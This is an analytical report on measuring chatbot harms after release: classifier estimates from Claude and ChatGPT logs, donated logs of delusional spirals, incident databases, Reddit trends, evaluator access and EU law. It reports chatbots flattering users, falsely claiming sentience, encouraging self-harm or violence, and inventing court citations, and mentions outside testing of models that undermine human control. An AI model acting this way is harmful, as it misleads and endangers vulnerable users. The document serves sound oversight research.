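The 0.076% rate for severe reality distortion potential amounts to about 1,140 conversations, which the classifier picked out of the 110,233 that had passed screening. If it wrongly rated just 1% of those 110,233 as severe, false alarms could account for nearly all of the 1,140. A check on 50 conversations cannot rule out a 1% error rate, because even a perfect score on 50 random conversations would leave error rates of up to about 6% plausible.

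Some of the definitions also make it hard to tell good advice from bad. Suppose someone describes being hit by their partner and asks Claude whether this is abuse. Claude says yes and urges them to leave. The classifier is designed to detect firm moral verdicts and directives like these, but they may be excellent advice. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that safety should come before autonomy in an acute crisis. But a classifier that has only the transcript cannot verify whether the partner is really violent.

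Good advice can also do harm that the classifier misses. If Claude helps someone word every difficult message and each draft is fine, the person may gradually stop trusting their own judgment. Each conversation could still get a low rating, since the study examined conversations one at a time and did not follow users across them.

The classifier also made some clear mistakes. It flagged users for treating Claude as their master when they had told Claude to call *them* "Master". The severe reality distortion category also includes made-up information, which could be an ordinary factual error, although outright fabrication was rare among the flagged conversations.

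For these reasons, the comparison between topics is better evidence than the absolute rates. Some of the gap between relationships and software may come from ordinary personal advice mistaken for deference, but it would take many such errors to explain an eightfold difference.

### Popular conversations, and more of them

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations where the potential was moderate or severe received a thumbs up more often than average.

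Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, which fits the regret many of them expressed. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. This harm could therefore go undetected in ratings, as the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update did.

Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. The researchers tested one from Anthropic on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed how common such replies were, so the model neither shared the bias in users' ratings nor offered much protection against it.

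Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise was spread over several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who rate conversations may have changed. Better models may also have reduced complaints about basic failures, making personal conversations a larger share of those rated. The study's data are not enough to separate these explanations, so the rise may reflect a change in the sample rather than more people at risk.

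### When only the use mix changes

The topic rates make it possible to work through part of the formula for expected harm. Suppose that 10% of all conversations move from software to relationships, and that the model stays the same. Each of those conversations had less than a 1% chance of showing moderate or severe disempowerment potential and now has about an 8% chance. The overall rate therefore rises by at least

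0.10 × (8% − 1%) = 0.7 percentage points

For a product with 100 million conversations a day, an increase of 0.7 percentage points would mean 700,000 more conversations with warning signs every day. The flagged conversations of all three kinds add up to at most 1.9% of the total, so the overall rate would rise by more than a third.

This result describes potential, not harm, and the logs give only a rough idea of how often one leads to the other.

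The calculation assumes that the rate within each topic stays fixed, which could easily be wrong. The overall rate would rise by less if the new conversations about relationships were mostly requests for gift ideas, and might rise by more if they came from people in the middle of a divorce. The rated conversations are evidence against the assumption. High-risk topics became more common during the year, but the rates within those topics also rose, so a change in the mix of topics cannot explain the whole increase.

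A conversation can belong to more than one topic, so multiplying every topic's share by its rate and adding the results would count some conversations twice. The 8% is also approximate. The chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure nearer 9.5%, which would raise the result to at least 0.85 points.

A shift of 10% of conversations to relationships and lifestyle would also be large, because the topic made up less than 8% of Claude conversations and would have to more than double. A shift of 1% would add at least 0.07 points.

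Even a modest shift in how people use the model could mislead a developer that watches only the overall rate. The developer might blame a new model for an increase caused by new uses, or miss a real deterioration because coding had grown at the same time. Comparing the old and new models within each topic would avoid most of this problem.

### How many ChatGPT users are in crisis?

OpenAI has published estimates for people as well as for messages. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the estimated share of weekly users who show each of three signs. The last column applies those shares to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reported that month.

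| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one message can be enough to count someone for the week, however many ordinary messages they send. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. For suicide, the message figure includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

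OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and the test finds 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 people without the disease, so only about 1% of those it flags have it.

OpenAI does not say how many of its flags are false. Even if nine in ten were, about 56,000 people a week would still show signs of psychosis or mania. The detection system must also miss some people, such as those who hide what they are going through.

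These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any crisis. A product with 800 million users would have many in crisis even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health. The figures also don't count people looking for help, since a person can show signs of mania while asking about a business plan. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* wrongly describes the 560,000 as users who turn to ChatGPT for mental health help.

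An impact assessment also needs to cover how ChatGPT replies to these users. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of conversation. In a test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people in the table, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. Judging replies is also partly a matter of opinion, and clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

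OpenAI does not appear to have updated its estimates of how many users are in crisis, but there is newer evidence about how AI systems reply to such users. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI systems. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic had given Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulated users more realistic. Logs can therefore improve the tests developers run before release, even when the logs can't show how much harm has occurred.

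### A tiny share of a very large number

Severe reality distortion potential is rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations on average, and presumably much less often in tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, the average rate would produce about 76,000 such conversations daily.

The first number is more useful to somebody deciding whether to use a chatbot, and the second to a developer deciding how many people to assign to the problem and whether a safeguard is worthwhile. The developer also needs to know how many ordinary conversations the safeguard would disrupt. A filter that wrongly interrupted 1% of harmless conversations would interrupt nearly a million a day, while catching at most 76,000 of the conversations it targets.

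A small percentage of heavy users can also be a large number of people. According to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, but even 1% of a million teenagers is 10,000 people.

The number of people behind the 76,000 conversations is harder to estimate. If every conversation carried the same risk, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one severe case. The real risk is probably concentrated in a much smaller group who have such conversations repeatedly, but the size of that group cannot be estimated from a study that cannot link conversations to people.

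### Logs from people who came to harm

Another approach is to start with people who say a chatbot harmed them and ask for their logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses 391,562 messages from 19 such people, some of them found through a support group. The messages come from 4,761 conversations, about 250 per person on average. One participant had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed the events described in the logs.

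The team read samples from the logs and drew up 28 labels, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", then had a language model apply them to every message. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging it in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged violence: a third of cases and 17%.

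Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. It is unclear which causes which, as with Fang and colleagues' finding about heavy use and loneliness.

These logs cannot show how common such cases are, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group of people who had similar conversations and were not harmed. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model, but the smaller number with GPT-5 also contained sycophancy and delusions.

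The donated logs add detail over a long period, including what happened to the person. According to *DelusionEval* (2026), existing collections of general chatbot use do not capture the long conversations of vulnerable people.

In a rare direct check for false alarms, two researchers also read every message that the study's model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. If violent messages were ten times rarer among ordinary users and the model raised the same number of false alarms, about 86% of its flags for violent thoughts would be wrong. Moore and colleagues therefore recommend caution about any proportion based on a language model's labels. This applies to the Claude and ChatGPT estimates as well as their own.

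Assigning a risk to each topic can miss harm, as one participant's log shows. This person began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A classifier would probably have put the early conversations under creative writing, a topic in which fewer than 1% of Claude conversations showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

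## Which harms do the logs miss, and who can check them?

Conversation logs don't record most of what happens outside the chat, including nearly all harm to people who never used the chatbot. Public incident reports and social media posts fill some of the gaps, but they have their own biases. Outsiders can rarely check what a company says about its logs. The evaluators that OpenAI admitted in late 2026 do not appear to have access to users' conversations, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's evaluators do.

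### Where logs fall short

A developer's logs have six main blind spots.

- What users do afterwards. If a chatbot tells someone with a brain haemorrhage to rest in a dark room, the log ends there, whether or not the person reaches a hospital.
- Third parties. A scammer's log contains a well-written letter, but not the person who loses their savings to it.
- Slow harm. A student who gets an outline for every essay may gradually lose the ability to plan one, though each request looks harmless.
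- Use of several products. Someone who wants to hear that their partner is cheating can ask one chatbot after another until one agrees. Each company sees only a short conversation.
- Business traffic. An employer's software may send job applications to a model through the API. The model's developer may have promised not to inspect that traffic, and even if it knows that the task is recruitment, it does not learn who unfairly missed out on a job.
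- Private machines. Someone who runs an open-weight image model at home can make sexual images of a classmate, and the developer gets no record at all.

Developers could reduce the first and third of these problems themselves by asking a sample of users a week later what they did with the advice, and by following the same account over months instead of rating each conversation separately. The other four problems need evidence from elsewhere.

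### Three kinds of evidence

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the evidence available after release into three kinds. Conversation logs are evidence of one kind, application usage.

| Evidence | Who usually has it | Gaps it can help fill | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage: which industries and applications use a model, and how much | Companies that host models, and business surveys | Business traffic, and open-weight models on rented servers | Private machines, and what people do with the answers |
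| Application usage: what people do with a particular product | The company that runs the application | Business traffic, and slow harm within one product | Other products, third parties and the aftermath |
| Impacts and incidents: what happened to people | Incident databases, surveys of affected people, and economic statistics | Aftermath, third parties, use of several products, and private machines | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

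The three kinds are much more useful together. Ten reports of dangerous medical advice would be alarming for a product that handles a thousand medical conversations a day, but much less so for one that handles ten million. Making this comparison requires both incident reports, for the cases, and usage data, for the number of conversations. Stein and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which links a drug's effects across the population to individual doctors' observations and can then add a warning label or withdraw the drug.

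AI has nothing this complete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds gaps in all three kinds of evidence. Researchers often have to reconstruct integration data from surveys and companies' voluntary reports. Companies collect application data inconsistently, and incident databases rely on voluntary reports and are hard to use together.

### Who gets hurt in reported incidents

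The largest gap in the logs is harm to third parties, who appear often in incident reports. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from two public databases whose entries people submit and review by hand. Two researchers classified every incident by who suffered harm, what the harm was and what went wrong. They trained on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled their disagreements.

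Most of the incidents harmed people or groups who were not using the system. Harms to autonomy, such as impersonation, were the most common category, and all but one of these cases harmed someone other than the user. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents (about 40%). Many of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Hallucination, where a system states something false as fact, appeared in 56 incidents and was the most common cause of harm to users.

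Some harms needed a mistake by both the system and the user. Several people gave courts false information that a chatbot had invented and they had not checked. One Canadian lawyer who cited fake cases said she had not realised that ChatGPT could invent them. Even when the user also makes a mistake, a developer could reduce such harm by making the model more accurate or warning users more clearly.

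Li and colleagues attributed only six incidents to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. This is weak evidence that many harmful uses are predictable, because researchers working from public reports can seldom tell what a developer had anticipated.

The incidents also give some evidence about models that people run without the developer's knowledge. Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make a fake nude image, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. The developer of such a model may have no logs of this abuse, but the victims can still report it.

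Incident databases are strongly biased towards events that make the news, so they are much more likely to include a deepfake of a politician than a person following bad advice about a headache. Both databases define an incident as a single event, which largely excludes dependence or declining skills. People also hide some uses, such as unauthorised use at school or work.

How the researchers coded the reports adds to the uncertainty. When a report did not say whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case. For example, after a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept only the two most severe. They judged severity partly by how large a group was affected, which favours harm to society over harm to one user.

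By contrast, an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues think the results differ because generative AI causes a different pattern of harm. This is plausible, since a deepfake is usually aimed at someone other than the user, but the earlier team had language models classify its incidents, so the difference in method may also contribute.

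The study therefore shows only that third parties suffer a lot of the harm from generative AI that becomes public, and can't establish that they suffer most of the harm overall. A developer that studies only its own users would miss much of the harm to third parties. It also has less commercial reason to look for that harm, because third parties are not customers who can cancel a subscription.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

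Social media is better than incident databases at detecting gradual change. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Software found 128 recurring features in the posts, such as requests for help or mentions of therapy. The researchers dropped 42 that were too general, too rare or outside the study's focus, and had a language model label which of the remaining 86 appeared in each post. They then looked for changes in each feature's trend around 12 major model releases.

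Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise around the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. There were 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, but only 364 about both. Dai and colleagues do not claim that GPT-4o caused the rise, and OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT's memory feature a few weeks earlier.

They also tested whether anyone could have noticed at the time. Their monitoring method compares new posts with older ones and sends an alert when a topic has grown by more than a set threshold, here 5%. Applied to the posts in date order, it would have sent an alert about therapy as early as 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

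The early alert is less impressive because the researchers already knew that therapy would turn out to be important. The same method would have sent an alert about posts thanking ChatGPT at around the same time, and a monitoring team in 2024 might not have known which alert to investigate. The features the software learned from the forum's first 16 weeks never triggered an alert about therapy. Even so, the posts were public, and reading a few hundred of them after an alert would have taken OpenAI little effort.

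Reddit users are more likely than the general population to be young, male, white and educated. People also post about what seems new or upsetting, so posts about a use can decline while the use continues. Posts about programming became less common, for example, perhaps because using ChatGPT for code had become routine or because programmers had moved to other forums.

More posts about therapy do not necessarily mean more harm either. Among posts about therapy but not attachment, 20% told a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

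The forum posts show how much a small use can matter to people. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts complained about the new model, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. At least 406 of them (30%) involved therapy or emotional attachment, although Chatterji and colleagues had found that only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The 30% exaggerates how many users were upset, because someone who has lost a companion has far more reason to post than someone whose spreadsheet help still works. But an assessor who ranked uses only by their share of messages would have put emotional uses near the bottom.

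### Who can check a company's figures?

Incident reports and Reddit posts can't confirm a figure such as OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. To check it, an outsider would need to know which conversations the company sampled, how it defined the signs and how often its classifier was wrong.

One route is vetted-researcher access, in which an authority approves researchers and a company must then give them unpublished data. The EU's Digital Services Act provides for this on very large platforms, but whether it applies to chatbots is a legal question. Stein and colleagues found in 2024 that outside researchers were often limited to public sources, and suggested that governments support broader access. Voluntary access is easier to arrange, but companies with more to hide may be less likely to agree to it.

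Users can also donate their conversations to researchers without the company's permission. Donations can cover several products, and researchers can ask the donors what happened next. Moore and colleagues used donated logs to study delusions. Dai and colleagues cite a study by Chowdhury and Garimella of donated ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which found that emotional use was growing there too. This supports the Reddit trend with evidence from a very different group of people. But donors choose to take part, so researchers can't use their logs to estimate how common a harm is among all users.

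The third route is to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Company | Evaluator | Main subject | Are users' conversations included? |
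|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from its models, and its safety practices | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control | Not listed |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not listed |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during a large training run, and the systems that monitor for it | Not listed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not listed |

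Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators' access includes models, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. The first assessments focus on training and OpenAI's internal use of its models. Training data may include past conversations from users who allowed this, but those conversations would not let an evaluator recheck OpenAI's estimates for all users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise limits the work to training, evaluations and internal deployment.

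Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts from training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so the public should find out if it requests usage data. It accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its report.

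OpenAI's chief executive promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. For studying harm to users, what researchers examine matters at least as much as how much access they have. Even unlimited access to training runs would reveal little about what happens to people who follow a chatbot's advice.

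METR's position at Anthropic is harder to judge. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR's team has tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports but can require it to remove certain information, including customer data. This suggests that the team may come across customer data, but it does not show that the team is allowed to analyse users' conversations or plans to.

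Both companies gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations for its simulated users. This may be the nearest thing to outside access, but it was not an audit of either company's figures.

### How much reading would an audit take?

Sharma and colleagues' classifier flagged about 1,140 Claude conversations for severe reality distortion potential. An outsider could check for false alarms by reading just 200 of them, chosen at random. That would be enough to estimate the share flagged correctly to within about 7 percentage points.

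Checking for missed cases would take much more reading. Suppose the classifier missed as many severe cases as it found, or about 0.076% of all conversations. An outsider would have to read about 13,000 random unflagged conversations to expect to find ten. Nearly all of the users affected would have had a stranger read a conversation that showed no sign of this problem.

### The privacy objection

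To monitor harm more closely, companies have to monitor private conversations more closely, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Detecting the harms that the logs miss would intrude on privacy even more. To detect slow harm, a company has to link one person's conversations over months. To detect when someone uses several products, companies would have to work out which customers they share. Hackers could steal the resulting records, and people who fear being watched may stop asking for help. On r/ChatGPT, posts about therapy were about twice as likely as other posts to mention privacy concerns.

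One technical way to protect users' privacy is to show staff only summaries of groups of conversations, as Anthropic's Clio does. This works well in ordinary cases, but Clio discards small groups, so a rare harm could be lost with them. Someone also has to read some conversations to check the software's accuracy.

Another option is to keep the data on the company's machines and let outsiders run their own analysis there, taking away only the totals. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals for such secure environments. These environments would reduce the risk of a leak through the outsiders, but the company would still hold the conversations and could leave some out.

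EU data protection law also limits companies to collecting the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Governments can ask for totals instead of individual records, as the UK's Office for National Statistics does with payment companies. A chatbot company could report the number of medical conversations each month without revealing anyone's symptoms. Donated logs rely on the user's consent, which does not cover the partner or colleague the user writes about.

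Legal limits on data collection conflict with the needs of an investigation because nobody knows beforehand which details will matter. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), monitoring records should be complete enough to trace the events that led to an incident, but companies should process as little sensitive data as possible. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, an investigator may have nothing to examine when a family reports a death two months later.

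Companies already store many conversations and analyse them with software, so an outside check of existing records may add less intrusion than it seems to. This supports auditing a small sample, but not collecting more data. It makes sense to start with incident reports, surveys and totals, which don't require anyone to read private chats, and to have people read only a few hundred flagged conversations. When open-weight models run on private machines, even that limited reading is impossible without monitoring people's own computers, and many people run models there to keep their conversations private.

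## What do current laws require to be assessed, and by whom?

None of the laws discussed here requires a developer to assess everything that people might do with a general-purpose chatbot. Two EU acts come closest. Duties under the AI Act depend on what a system is for and how capable its model is, and the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) depend on how many people use a service. Some of the most relevant duties have not started yet. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the DSA's strictest rules for ChatGPT, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, start on 2 December 2027.

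### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In the Act, the developer is called a "provider", and a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own headache therefore has no duties under the Act.

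*Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives the two definitions that set the scope of an assessment. The intended purpose is the use the developer specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is predictable use outside that purpose, including use that results from interaction with other systems.

The intended purpose largely decides whether a system is high-risk. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and credit. The developer of a high-risk system must estimate the risks of both its intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and keep revising the assessment as evidence of real use comes in. If a system is not high-risk, its developer has none of these duties, however predictable the misuse. (The new ban on nudification systems works differently, since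 foreseeable misuse can be enough to trigger it.)

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent developers from avoiding the high-risk rules by staying vague about what a chatbot is for. If a developer presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help if the developer's marketing or examples promoted it.

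The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may be hard to rebut. A chatbot advertised as a helper for any office task would probably be presumed high-risk. But the guidelines are a non-binding draft that the Commission published for comment on 19 May 2026, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

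### An employer ranks job applicants with a chatbot

Suppose a recruiter at a private company uploads 200 CVs to a general chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates. Evaluating job applicants is on the Act's high-risk list. The Act exempts minor tasks, but not systems that profile people, and ranking applicants is a form of profiling. Having the recruiter check the ranking would not change the classification. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exemption.

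Who has to assess the chatbot depends on what its developer has said about recruitment.

If the developer has not excluded this use, the draft guidelines would make the chatbot high-risk from the start. The developer would have to assess the risks to applicants, confirm before release that the system meets the Act's requirements, and monitor it afterwards. The employer, as a deployer, would have lighter duties. It would have to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, watch for problems, and tell applicants and workers' representatives that it uses the system.

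If the developer has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment as a use of its AI system, an employer that uses the system for recruitment takes on the developer's duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* applies this rule to anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk, and explicitly covers general-purpose systems. The original developer then no longer counts as the provider of that specific system.

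The original developer would normally still have to give the employer technical documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing. The amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 added fines for failing to do so. But the developer does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

The employer could therefore have to assess a chatbot that it did not build and cannot inspect. Another paragraph of the same article may help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the supplier of any AI system or model used in it on the information and access the provider needs. It is unclear how this requirement fits with the developer's right to refuse help, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article.

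A company could also end up in this position by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft bans the use of its Copilot assistant for filtering job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. A lawyer quoted in the article calls the rule potentially a "massive time bomb", because companies could become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. The definitions do not settle whether a company is responsible when an employee breaks its policy.

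None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Developers update chatbots often, so a chatbot's exemption may not last long.

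### Who must assess effects on fundamental rights?

The employer in this example would not have to make the AI Act's own impact assessment, the fundamental rights impact assessment. The wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* limits it to three groups of deployers:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
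- organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

A city council that used a high-risk system to rank applicants would have to carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain that did the same would not, even though the applicants would face similar risks.

The council would have to describe how, when and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and how they might be harmed, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. It would have to do this before first using the system and update the assessment if those facts change. The council can describe actual use much more closely than a developer can, because it knows which jobs it is filling and who applies. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 with the other rules for listed high-risk uses. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments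 in the EU's AI Act* argues that this duty is a minimum, so national governments may demand a more rigorous assessment from their public bodies.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already covers the supermarket. It requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Ranking job applicants by machine would probably qualify. The requirement applies whether or not the AI Act classes the chatbot as high-risk, and the employer has to base the assessment on what it will do with the CVs. This assessment can also supply part of a fundamental rights assessment, though activeMind.legal notes that it cannot replace one entirely. The July amendment lets deployers refer to or copy the relevant parts of the data protection assessment.

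For now, an employer in the EU that uses a chatbot to rank job applicants has to think mainly about data protection. Until December 2027, the high-risk rules do not require the chatbot's developer to consider those applicants.

### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act regulates models separately, whatever the purpose of the systems built on them. The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others.

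Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

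The Act says little about how to do any of this. The details are in a Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign. Before release, a signatory has to:

1. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, for example to public health or fundamental rights.
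2. Analyse each risk with model evaluations, other evidence and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is.
3. Compare the result with limits that it set beforehand, and hold back or restrict the model if the risk is unacceptable.
4. Report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

After release, a signatory must keep gathering information about the model's capabilities and effects. If it runs its own product on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it must also monitor the model inside that product. Suggested methods include collecting feedback from end users, talking to affected groups, and watching public forums for patterns of use. For its most capable models, the signatory generally has to update its report to the AI Office at least every six months. It must also update a report sooner if it has reason to think the original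 conclusions no longer hold.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires developers to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking that the whole process works. Developers must give the people assigned these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

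A developer cannot satisfy the Code with a developer-stage assessment alone. But the Code only requires it to follow up systemic risks, and most harms that depend on the user may fall outside that category. If a chatbot regularly gives patients bad advice because they leave out a symptom, its developer must first decide whether the problem meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, and the Code requires action only if it does. The Code also has limited legal force. The July amendment states that signing it does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act, and a developer that does not sign can show compliance in another way.

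### The DSA and ChatGPT

The DSA regulates online services, whatever technology they use. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large.

The company behind a designated service must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and before it launches any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover the design and functioning of the service and its related systems, and how people use the service. The company must then reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit every year.

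On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to receive such a designation. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, up from 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Both figures exclude people who used ChatGPT without the search function, so they don't measure its total number of users in the EU.

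The Commission decided that ChatGPT meets the DSA's definition of a search engine. Lawyers had debated whether it does, because ChatGPT writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission's reason was that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, including by searching the web.

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says that the services have four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet their new duties. OpenAI's first assessment was therefore not yet due in early December. Press reports differ on the date. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, gives the end of December, while Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, wrongly gives the end of November.

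The public will probably have to wait longer to read OpenAI's assessment. A company sends its finished assessment to the Commission, but has until three months after receiving the audit report to publish it. The first platforms designated under the DSA published theirs about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would appear around April 2028, when the mix of uses people make of ChatGPT may have changed considerably.

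### Do the duties reach ordinary chat?

Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and these include much of the use that most concerns an assessor, such as a teenager confiding in the chatbot every night. It is still unclear whether the DSA requires OpenAI to assess these conversations.

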